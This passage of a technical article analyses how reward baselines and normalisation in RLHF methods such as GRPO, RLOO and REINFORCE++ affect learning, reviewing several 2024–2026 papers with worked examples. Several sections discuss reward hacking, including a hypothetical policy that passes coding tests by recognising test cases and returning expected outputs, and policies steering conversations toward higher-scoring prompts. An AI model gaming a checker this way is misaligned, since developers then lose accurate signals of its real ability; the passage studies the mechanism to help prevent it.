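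They also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction and scored the same answers again. For every scorer, the scores still clustered strongly by original prompt. Part of the effective prompt offset therefore comes from the text of the answers, which resemble one another because they respond to the same request. That part stays constant across a prompt's answers only while those answers remain similar.

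### When an offset depends on the format of the answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine a case where the answers are no longer alike. They begin with an offset $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, but argue that such a term is hard for a network to learn when it reads prompt and answer as one text. If every training answer to a request for an academic paper is an academic paper, the network may attach the extra reward to the combination of request and format. They call this term prompt-template bias and write it as $C(x, \bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the average answer to the prompt.

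On the training pairs, this term is an offset that cancels from the loss, because both answers have the requested format. It is no longer an offset when the policy is asked for a brief and writes an academic paper on the right theme. For the request $x_b$, the brief receives $C(x_b, \bar y_b)$ and the paper receives $C(x_b, \bar y_a)$. Centring removes the average of the two and leaves their difference, so the paper can still get the higher reward.

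The argument assumes that a reward model that learns to give papers a bonus when the prompt requests a paper will also give them that bonus when the prompt requests a brief. Wang, Shi and colleagues consider this highly likely but do not prove it. They show that an ordinary reward model gave very high scores to technology articles in their dataset of 50,000 prompt–response pairs in 20 formats. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the model scored a technology article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

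The proposed remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second output to the reward model at the last token of the prompt. The method trains this output to predict the average reward of the answers to that prompt, then subtracts the prediction from each answer's reward before reinforcement learning. Because the model reads from left to right, the prediction cannot depend on the answer. The subtraction is therefore per-prompt centring with a learned baseline, and it cannot reorder answers to the same prompt. Yet the calibrated model did reorder the two answers above, scoring the advertisement −4.19 and the article −5.76. This change must come from the retraining, because the added loss pulls the rewards of both answers in a training pair towards their shared prediction, which alters the network that scores them.

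After PPO training of Llama-2-7b, calibration raised the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons also fell, from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrected for length scored 3.67 on MT-Bench. None of these benchmarks measures how often the trained policy answers in the wrong format, so they don't establish that calibration fixed the problem it was designed for.

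### Rewards that ignore the prompt

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the reward differently, into a prompt-free part $r_2(y)$ and a prompt-related part $r_1(x,y)$. The prompt-free part depends only on the answer, so it is not the same as a reward with the prompt offset removed. Two answers to the same prompt generally have different values of $r_2(y)$, and centring preserves this difference in full.

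The part of the reward that depends only on the answer can be large. Mao and colleagues recomputed the reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers from an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, after swapping in random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred around their original values, even though the answers no longer matched the prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss allows this because most pairs of answers occur under only one prompt, so a model can learn to separate them without using the prompt.

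To estimate the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ between two answers, they look for the number that leaves no preference on average over the prompts that could have produced the pair:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search finds the answer without training another model. The reward model then trains first on pairs whose prompt-free gap is small, and on the rest later.

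One test added copies of half the training pairs with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt also asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected answer the right one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would therefore see contradictory labels. Ordinary training on this mixture gave an average of 46.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer comparisons. The proposed method gave 51.6, close to the 52.0 from training on the unaltered pairs alone.

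A preference that ignores the prompt isn't always an error, since clear grammar improves almost any answer. Mao and colleagues also warn that the additive split may be inaccurate, so they do not use $r_1$ as a reward. Their remedy changes how the reward model is trained. If centring is the only later adjustment, errors in within-prompt differences have to be corrected during that training.

### Errors that do no harm

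Not every error that survives centring leads to hacking. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on how fast true reward rises under the policy gradient. They analyse one prompt with a finite set of answers, a softmax policy and exact gradients. If the policy's features for different answers are unrelated (orthonormal), the logit $z_y$ of answer $y$ changes at the rate

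$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, which appears here even without a baseline, as in the covariance form of the gradient. An error therefore matters according to where it places an answer relative to $V$ and how often the policy gives that answer.

They identify two kinds of benign error. The first is a wrong score that is still below the initial expected reward. Since $V$ never falls under exact gradients, the answer generally gains no probability, and the error is harmless unless that answer was actually the best one. The second is a wrong score for an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The guarantee for these rare answers is weak, because keeping two policies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to training time $T$ requires the initial probability of the misjudged answers to be at most $2\epsilon/(\Delta\,e^{10B^2T})$,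 where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ the largest feature length. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = B = 1$, that is about 1 in 110,000 at $T = 1$ and 1 in 2.4 billion at $T = 2$. A rare exploit may be harmless in a short run but dominate a long one, as it does in the ideal policy when $\beta$ is small.

Other errors in the reward can help the policy learn the best answer. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 0.30, and 69 bad answers have reward −1 and probability 0.01 each. The expected reward is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$, and the best answer's at only $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$. The best answer loses probability at first because the mediocre answer's logit rises so much faster. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the expected reward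 drops to −0.98, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start.

The main theorem of Shang and colleagues generalises this. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the mistaken one. The same mechanism makes some errors harmful without any hacking, because a bad answer with a middling proxy reward can slow the policy's progress towards a better answer that scores higher.

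These results concern an idealised policy, and the experiments with language models support them only in part. Shang and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO against thirteen reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking when the rejected answers all score below the policy's expected reward for the prompt. The second measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the largest improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

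In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as beginning the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Changing 0.5 to 0 while keeping 0 and 1 the same is a non-linear transformation of the reward, so no baseline could have the same effect.

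### Conversations of several turns

Offsets are harmless in the single-turn case because the policy cannot choose its prompts. In a conversation, the policy has partial control over later prompts because each reply influences what the user writes next. Shang and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue to future work. The effect of centring in that setting can be derived from the definitions, but the result is not an experimental finding.

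Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to the user's message in turn $t$, $y_t$ the reply and $r_t$ its reward. Let $v(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t]$ be the current policy's expected reward for that turn. To credit a reply with its consequences, the algorithm adds up the rewards from turn $t$ onwards. If it subtracts a baseline that depends only on $x_t$, the expected advantage of the reply is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_t, y_t] + \sum_{k>t} \mathbb{E}\big[v(x_k) \mid x_t, y_t\big] - b(x_t).$$

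The later terms $v(x_k)$ include the offsets of later prompts, and $y_t$ affects which prompts those are. These offsets therefore bias the reward for $y_t$, which gives the policy an incentive to steer towards prompts with high offsets.

Now suppose that the algorithm first replaces every turn's reward with its excess, $r_k - v(x_k)$, and then adds up the excesses. For any later turn,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_k - v(x_k) \mid x_t, y_t\big] = 0 \qquad (k > t),$$

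because the excess averages zero in every situation that the conversation can reach. Only the excess of turn $t$ itself remains, and the incentive to steer disappears.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to stay on the user's question or to change the subject, and the reward model scores all replies on the new subject four points higher.

| First reply | Reward in turn 1 | Expected reward in turn 2 | Expected credit with a baseline only | Expected credit with excess rewards |
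|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the question | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | 6 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

With only a baseline, training reinforces changing the subject. With excess rewards it reinforces staying on the question.

Replacing the rewards changes the objective. The subtracted $v(x_k)$ depends on the earlier reply $y_t$, so it isn't a valid baseline for that reply. The replacement also removes the incentive to steer when steering is useful. If the first reply were a clarifying question that made a much better second answer possible, the numbers could be the same, and training would discourage the question. The cancellation also requires $v$ to match the current policy. If $v$ is too low in some situations, the policy still has an incentive to reach them. If $v$ is the expected reward of a fixed model, the policy has an incentive to reach situations where it beats that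 model by the most.

PPO's value function leaves the incentive to steer in place, even though it enters at every turn. It estimates all the reward still to come, written $V(x_t)$, and the one-step advantage is $r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$. Each turn's advantage adds the value of the next situation, and the following turn's advantage subtracts it. Summing the advantages from turn $t$ to the end of the conversation therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward over those turns minus $V(x_t)$, which is an ordinary baseline.

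## What happens when rewards are also divided by their spread?

Dividing centred rewards by their standard deviation changes what training optimises, because it magnifies differences in reward most where the rewards are close together. The policy then learns faster from those small differences, whether they reflect quality or errors in the reward.

### GRPO's advantage

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. For a group of $G$ answers with mean reward $\bar r$, the full formula for the advantage of answer $i$ is

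$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipping and averages over the answer's length, a division separate from the one by the spread. It applies the KL penalty outside the advantage, so dividing by the spread does not rescale the penalty.

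Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, because $r_i - \bar r$ and $s$ change by the same factor. Developers therefore don't need to adjust the step size to the scale of each reward model. But the division also discards the size of the differences between rewards, which may have been informative.

### Pass/fail rewards

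Suppose a checker gives 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails, and a share $p$ of the group passes. The mean reward is $p$, and the variance is

$$s^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the two possible advantages are therefore

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

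For groups of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Answers that pass | Pass, centring only | Fail, centring only | Pass, with division | Fail, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.500 | −0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Centring already gives a lone success a larger advantage than a common one. Dividing by the spread then multiplies the advantages by 3.02 in the lopsided groups and by 2 in the balanced group. The absolute advantages still add up to more in the balanced group than in a lopsided one (8.0 against 5.3), but the gap is proportionally smaller than with centring alone (4.0 against 1.75).

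### From success rate to arcsine

In a very large group, the observed pass rate matches the policy's true success rate, so $p$ can stand for both. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that GRPO's expected gradient for the prompt is then the ordinary gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Integrating that factor gives the objective that it implies:

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big].$$

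With centring alone, training maximises the average of $p$ over the prompts. With the division as well, it maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which rises from 0 to $\pi$ and is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, adds 0.083 to this objective, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.020.

Dividing by the spread doesn't change the best policy for a single prompt with no KL penalty, because the normalised objective, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, increases whenever $p$ does. The best policy can change when prompts share parameters and raising $p$ on one lowers it on another, or when the objective includes a KL penalty.

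Dividing the reward by its spread does not change the KL penalty. The spread of a pass/fail reward is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers pass and $\beta = 1$. Under the ordinary objective, the ideal policy passes 2.7% of the time. With the division, the objective becomes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ minus the same penalty, where $p$ is the pass rate, and the ideal policy passes about 15% of the time. A larger $\beta$ could undo the change for this prompt, but no single value could do so for prompts with different pass rates.

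### A hard prompt that only an exploit can pass

Suppose the prompt is a programming task that the policy cannot solve, but one answer in a hundred passes anyway by recognising the test cases and returning the expected outputs. With eight answers per group, 92% of groups contain no such answer, so all their advantages are zero. When a group contains exactly one such answer, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.875 under centring alone.

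Suppose a change to the shared parameters makes the exploit one percentage point more common but lowers the success rate on another prompt, which the policy solves honestly half the time. With centring alone, training favours the change if that success rate falls by less than one point. Dividing by the spread as well raises this limit to 1.4 points for groups of eight, 3.4 points for groups of 64 and 5.0 points for very large groups. The limit is lower for small groups because a group of eight that contains both a pass and a fail cannot have a spread below 0.33. Larger groups give a more accurate estimate of the spread, but they also give rare exploits more weight.

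Dividing by the spread also makes a rare exploit become common sooner. If a single logit controls the exploit and training follows the exact gradient, the exploit takes 108 units of training time to grow from 1% to 50% of answers with centring alone, but 20 units with the division as well. If the step size is halved so that both methods move equally fast at a success rate of 50%, the division still shortens the time to 39 units.

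Later in training, once seven answers in eight use the exploit, the division increases the penalty on the one honest attempt that fails, changing its advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. The division also boosts rare real solutions as much as rare exploits, so developers who want the policy to learn from those solutions have a reason to keep it if the checker is hard to fool.

### Near-ties

Reward models give graded scores, so the spread within a group can be much smaller than with a pass/fail checker. Take four answers with rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500. Their mean is 0.50025 and their standard deviation is 0.000433. The advantages are

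$$\frac{0.00075}{0.000433} = 1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-0.00025}{0.000433} = -0.58.$$

Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ makes almost no difference, while one of $10^{-4}$ lowers the first answer's advantage in the near-tie to 1.41, which is still large. GRPO therefore updates the policy almost equally strongly in both cases, even though the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the better answer 50.02% of the time when the gap is 0.001 and 73% of the time when it is 1.

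This matters for the biases that survive centring. In the notation of the last section, suppose the answers in a group have equal quality and differ only in a feature $\phi$ that earns $w$ undeserved points per unit. With $w$ positive, the advantages are

$$\frac{w\,(\phi_i - \bar\phi)}{w\,s_\phi} = \frac{\phi_i - \bar\phi}{s_\phi},$$

where $s_\phi$ is the spread of the feature within the group. The size of the bias cancels. With centring, a reward model that slightly overvalues a phrase gives it a slight push. With the division, the phrase gets the full push on every prompt where the answers are otherwise equally good. Where quality differs widely, $s$ is larger and the bias counts for less.

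When the reward depends on chance, dividing by the spread can change which answer is best even for a single prompt. Bereket and Leskovec study this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), where a model predicts the probability of a random event. They find that the expected advantage is proportional to the true advantage without the division, but that dividing adds a bias that depends on the policy.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance of happening, half the answers in a group predict 69% and half predict 71%, and the reward is one minus the squared error. If the event happens, the higher prediction earns 0.012 more. If it doesn't, the lower prediction earns 0.028 more. The expected gap is $0.7 \times 0.012 - 0.3 \times 0.028 = 0$, as it should be when both predictions are equally far from the true probability. After dividing by the spread, the better prediction gets an advantage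 of +1 and the worse one gets −1, whether or not the event happens. The higher prediction therefore has an expected advantage of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training keeps raising the prediction beyond 70% and the policy becomes overconfident. The division can thus harm training even when the reward is sound, though this isn't reward hacking, since the expected reward falls too.

### Evidence from image generation

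Two studies connect dividing by the spread to reward hacking, both in models that generate images from text. GRPO uses the same advantage formula for these models as for language models, but the policies and rewards differ.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the amplification of near-ties an "illusory advantage". They trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt and several reward models. Scores rose throughout training, but images became oversaturated with one reward model, HPSv2, and unnaturally dark with another, UnifiedReward. They attribute these flaws to reward models giving similar images almost identical scores, which makes $s$ small, so dividing by it inflates tiny differences.

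Their remedy replaces the scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. On their own benchmark for following prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training on HPSv2, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward, and 69.5 after training on win rates.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the spread, because Pref-GRPO still divides the win rates by their spread. Win rates also don't reflect how much better one image is than another. If the comparisons rank eight images consistently, the best one gets an advantage of 1.53 however small its lead. The improvement may therefore come from more reliable comparisons. The evidence of hacking is also mixed. HPSv2's lower benchmark score is consistent with hacking, but three image-quality measures that no run had optimised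 rose in both runs that Wang, Li and colleagues describe as hacked. Those measures are also learned models and may favour the same image features as the reward models, so the evidence for hacking is mainly how the images look.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *GARDO*. They trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using groups of 24 images, both with and without dividing rewards by their spread. One proxy reward measured whether the image contained the requested text, and the other measured whether it showed the right objects in the right numbers and positions. One of the independent measures was HPSv3, a model of human preferences that the runs did not optimise.

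| Training | Text task: proxy | Text task: HPSv3 | Object task: proxy | Object task: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Same, without the division | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Without the division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |

Removing the division improved HPSv3 on both tasks, as well as the other five independent measures, including image diversity. The proxy scores barely changed, so slower optimisation is an unlikely explanation. But the improvement was small, recovering 13% of the loss in HPSv3 on the text task and 6% on the object task, and the results have no error bars. Adding a KL penalty restored HPSv3 completely but clearly lowered the proxy reward. He and colleagues conclude that removing the division is useful but insufficient.

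### Lucky guesses

A different concern applies to pass/fail rewards in language models. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a policy can reach a correct final answer by guessing. They split the success rate into

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of success through reasoning and $p_g$ the probability that a guess is right. On a question with four options, $p_g$ is about 0.25. A policy that reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time therefore succeeds 32.5% of the time, and fewer than a third of its successes come from reasoning. If only one answer in a group of sixteen is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 even if it was a guess. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious".

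Models can also guess on problems without listed options. In MATH, a standard set of competition problems, they found that 56% of the training problems have answers that a model could plausibly guess, such as small whole numbers. Always answering "2" would score 2.69%.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer minus the ratio of correct to wrong answers in the group. A wrong answer's advantage therefore still depends on how many answers are correct, although they present SignBalance as removing that dependence. If fifteen of sixteen answers are correct, the wrong one gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. SignBalance divides the centred reward by the failure rate $1-p$ instead of the standard deviation, so it also changes the objective, to $-\log(1-p)$, which favours prompts that the policy has nearly solved.

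They trained two small Qwen models on MATH and measured average accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.78 |

With the smaller model, SignBalance's largest gains came on multiple-choice tests such as AQuA, where it scored 35.4 against GRPO's 29.5. But if the division were the main cause of the problem, Dr. GRPO, which removes it, should have done better than GRPO, and it did not. Answers to the MATH training problems are also harder to guess than answers to multiple-choice questions. In the largest category, whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess succeeds 4.8% of the time. Wang, Basu and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by the same benchmark average, and did not measure how often the trained models guessed.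 Their results show that a different weighting can help, but don't establish that GRPO's division taught the models to guess.

### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. In their account, a prompt's success rate $p$ follows an S-shaped curve as the parameters change. The curve is nearly flat when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds, and an optimiser can safely take larger steps where the curve bends less. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small at both ends of the curve, lengthens the steps there.

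Their proof makes this precise for a simplified policy whose logits are linear in the parameters. They assume that the checker is correct, each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and each update uses the exact gradient for one randomly chosen prompt. They show that the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ measures the size of the policy's features. This bound holds at the current parameters, but an update moves away from them. They therefore prove a looser bound, $\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, that holds throughout a small neighbourhood, and show that a GRPO step stays inside it. A step of length proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ then guarantees progress.

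The main comparison also assumes that updates on one prompt do not affect the others. Under that assumption, the guaranteed progress per step is

$$\frac{\|\nabla p\|^2}{2nX^2} \;\text{ without the division, and }\; \frac{\|\nabla p\|^2}{5nX^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\text{ with it,}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. The second is larger when $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is below 0.4, which means a success rate below 20% or above 80%. For prompts in between, the guarantee is better without the division. The overall guarantee favours the division if the spread, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, and Ge and colleagues found that their runs met this condition. The assumption that prompts do not interact held less well, because gradients from different prompts were nearly unrelated at the start but became more similar during training.

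They tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with groups of eight. Over three runs, the division raised final accuracy from 95.1% to 97.2% on the easier problems and from 84.2% to 87.1% on the harder ones. Both methods used the step size that worked best without the division, so the comparison didn't favour GRPO. The gap opened midway through training, when success rates differed most between prompts. In a three-run test with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, the division brought no gain (85.9% against 86.1%). With groups of eight, the division can weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another, and few prompts still produced both right and wrong answers.

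This account is compatible with the concerns about hacking, because both describe the same factor $1/s$. The proof shows how to raise the proxy reward efficiently, and it assumes that the proxy is correct. If the checker accepts an exploit, then by the same argument progress towards the exploit should also be faster. Whether the answers improve depends on why the spread is small. With a reliable pass/fail checker, a small spread means that the prompt is very hard or nearly solved, and the remaining differences between answers are real. With a learned reward model, the answers may be equally good, and their scores may differ only because of the model's errors. A flat reward curve makes a large step safe for the optimiser, but it is no evidence that the step improves the answers.

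It is also possible to keep the step size without changing the objective. Ge and colleagues propose drawing each prompt $x$ with probability proportional to its spread $s_x$ and then dividing by $s_x$ as usual. Writing $p_x$ for the prompt's success rate, the expected update is

$$\sum_x \frac{s_x}{\sum_{x'} s_{x'}}\cdot\frac{\nabla p_x}{s_x} = \frac{\sum_x \nabla p_x}{\sum_{x'} s_{x'}},$$

which points in the same direction as the update with centring alone. In the 7-billion-parameter test, this method reached 87.1%, a lead of about one point over both alternatives, although it has to estimate the spreads from past groups. The same algebra would apply to a learned reward: near-tied prompts would still produce large updates, but training would rarely draw them. An exploit would then have the same average influence as it has under centring.

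## Does it matter whether rewards are compared within a prompt or across the batch?

Whether rewards are compared within a prompt or across the batch matters when the algorithm divides rewards, and much less when it subtracts from them. Subtracting the average reward of the whole batch, meaning all the answers in a training step, gives nearly the same expected update as subtracting each prompt's own average, but with more noise. Dividing by each prompt's own spread changes the relative size of reward gaps on different prompts, which dividing by the batch's spread preserves. Some researchers claim that per-prompt statistics make reward hacking more likely, but their main experiments change several things at once.

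### Six estimates of the expected reward

PPO gets its baseline from a value network (or critic). RLOO averages the rewards of the other answers in the group, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO average the rewards of the whole group. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further options. ReMax generates one extra answer by always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and uses its reward as the baseline. The paper's own method, REINFORCE++, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, so it can work with a single answer per prompt.

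Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), also sample one answer per prompt, but they keep a running estimate $\hat v(x)$ for each prompt. After each new reward $r$, they update it:

$$\hat v_{\text{new}}(x) = \hat v_{\text{old}}(x) + \eta\,\big(r - \hat v_{\text{old}}(x)\big).$$

The weight $\eta$ is larger when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt, so outdated results count for less. With the paper's settings, the estimate reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 answers. The advantage uses the estimate from before the update, which does not depend on the answer being scored.

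| Method | Baseline | Extra cost | Bias in the expected update | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's prediction | A second network, typically as large as the policy | None if the critic serves only as a baseline | Prediction errors |
| RLOO | Mean of the other answers | Several answers per prompt | None | Few answers to average |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy answer | One extra answer per prompt | None | The greedy answer may be atypical |
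| GRPO, Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Several answers per prompt | Smaller by $1/G$, same direction (before any division) | Few answers to average |
| SPO | Running estimate for the prompt | Eight answers per prompt at the start | None | The estimate lags behind the policy |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | None | Smaller by $1/N$ for $N$ answers, same direction (before any division) | Different reward levels between prompts |

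PPO's critic provides a baseline. When the setting $\lambda$ in PPO's usual advantage formula is below one, the critic's predictions also replace part of the actual reward, so errors in those predictions bias the update.

To compare the baselines, take the two prompts from the earlier worked example. The honest answer and the exploit score 8 and 9 on prompt A, and 1 and 2 on prompt B. Suppose the policy now uses the exploit 30% of the time, and the batch contains four answers to each prompt, one of which uses the exploit. The critic predicts 8.6 and 1.1, and the running estimates are 8.2 and 1.2 (all four numbers are invented). Before any division, the advantages are:

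| Baseline | A: exploit | A: honest | B: exploit | B: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected reward | +0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Critic | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| Other answers (RLOO) | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| Greedy answer (ReMax) | +1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Running estimate (SPO) | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
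| Batch mean (REINFORCE++) | +4.25 | +3.25 | −2.75 | −3.75 |

The exploit's advantage is one point above the honest answer's in every row except RLOO's, where the gap is 1.33 because RLOO's advantages are 4/3 times the group-mean ones. None of these baselines reduces the incentive to exploit. The batch mean does not remove the prompt offsets, so it adds noise, as the common baseline of 5 did in the earlier example.

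Xu and Ding tested how much this noise matters by removing the running estimate from SPO and keeping the batch normalisation, which left the batch mean as the only baseline. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, dropped sharply. The full SPO method matched GRPO's average accuracy on five competition benchmarks (56.0% against 55.7%). It did better when they scored the most common of 32 answers (63.8% against 60.4%), though it also chooses its training prompts differently from GRPO.

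### Are group-relative advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that with pass/fail rewards, the group mean leads GRPO to underestimate advantages on hard prompts and overestimate them on easy ones. If the policy's true success rate on a prompt is $p$ and the group's is $\hat p$, an answer with reward $r$ has a true advantage of $r - p$ and an estimated advantage of $r - \hat p$. The error, $p - \hat p$, is therefore the same for every answer in the group.

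Over all groups this error averages zero. Yang and colleagues look only at mixed groups, which contain at least one pass and one fail, because the others produce no update. In mixed groups of size $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight, this gives 0.176, so the average advantage is 0.076 too low. For $p = 0.9$ it is too high by the same amount, and for $p = 0.5$ there is no error. The cause is easiest to see on very hard prompts, where $p$ is below $1/G$. Every mixed group contains at least one pass, and a single pass is enough to lift $\hat p$ above $p$.

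The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that the policy learns too little from hard prompts, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Here are the average advantages for $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight:

| Answer | Exact advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Fail | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

Failing answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in groups where every answer fails. Averaged over all groups, both passing and failing answers receive 7/8 of their exact advantage, a factor of $(G-1)/G$. In mixed groups, 17.6% of answers pass, compared with 10% overall, so a mixed group pushes the policy towards passing about 1.5 times as strongly as an exact gradient would.

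Some algorithms discard groups with identical rewards and draw new prompts to replace them. With centring alone, this does not change the balance between prompts, because a hard prompt contributes fewer groups but each produces a proportionally larger update. If the algorithm instead keeps sampling groups for the same prompt until it finds one with differing rewards, very hard and very easy prompts get extra weight.

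Yang and colleagues' remedy, HA-DW, compares a group's pass rate with a running average over past batches. When the group's pass rate is below this average, HA-DW increases the advantages of passing answers and reduces the penalties on failing ones. When it is above the average, HA-DW does the opposite. If the running average is 0.5 and one answer in eight passes, the method multiplies the passing answer's advantage by 1.45 and the failing answers' by 0.69, apart from a constant factor common to both. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

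Since the original estimate had the right direction on average, the improvement probably comes from giving rare successes more weight, which changes the objective. If the rare success on a hard prompt is an exploit, HA-DW strengthens it as much as it would a legitimate solution.

### What changes when the divisor comes from the batch

REINFORCE++ has two variants, and only the basic one drops the comparison within a prompt. It subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other, REINFORCE++ with baseline, samples several answers per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then normalises the results over the batch. If the batch consists of whole groups, the centred rewards already average zero, so normalising only changes their scale. The variant is then the same as Dr. GRPO's centring followed by division by the same number for every prompt.

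Dividing every prompt's advantages by the same number keeps small reward gaps small. GRPO treats the near-tie from the last section (0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500) almost the same as the clear win (1, 0, 0 and 0). If both groups are in one batch and the divisor is the batch's spread, their best answers get advantages of 0.002 and 2.45 respectively. A reward model's slight preference for some phrase therefore has only a slight effect, as it does with centring alone. The common divisor also leaves the trade-off between prompts unchanged, so a rare exploit on a hard prompt doesn't get the extra weight that GRPO gives it.

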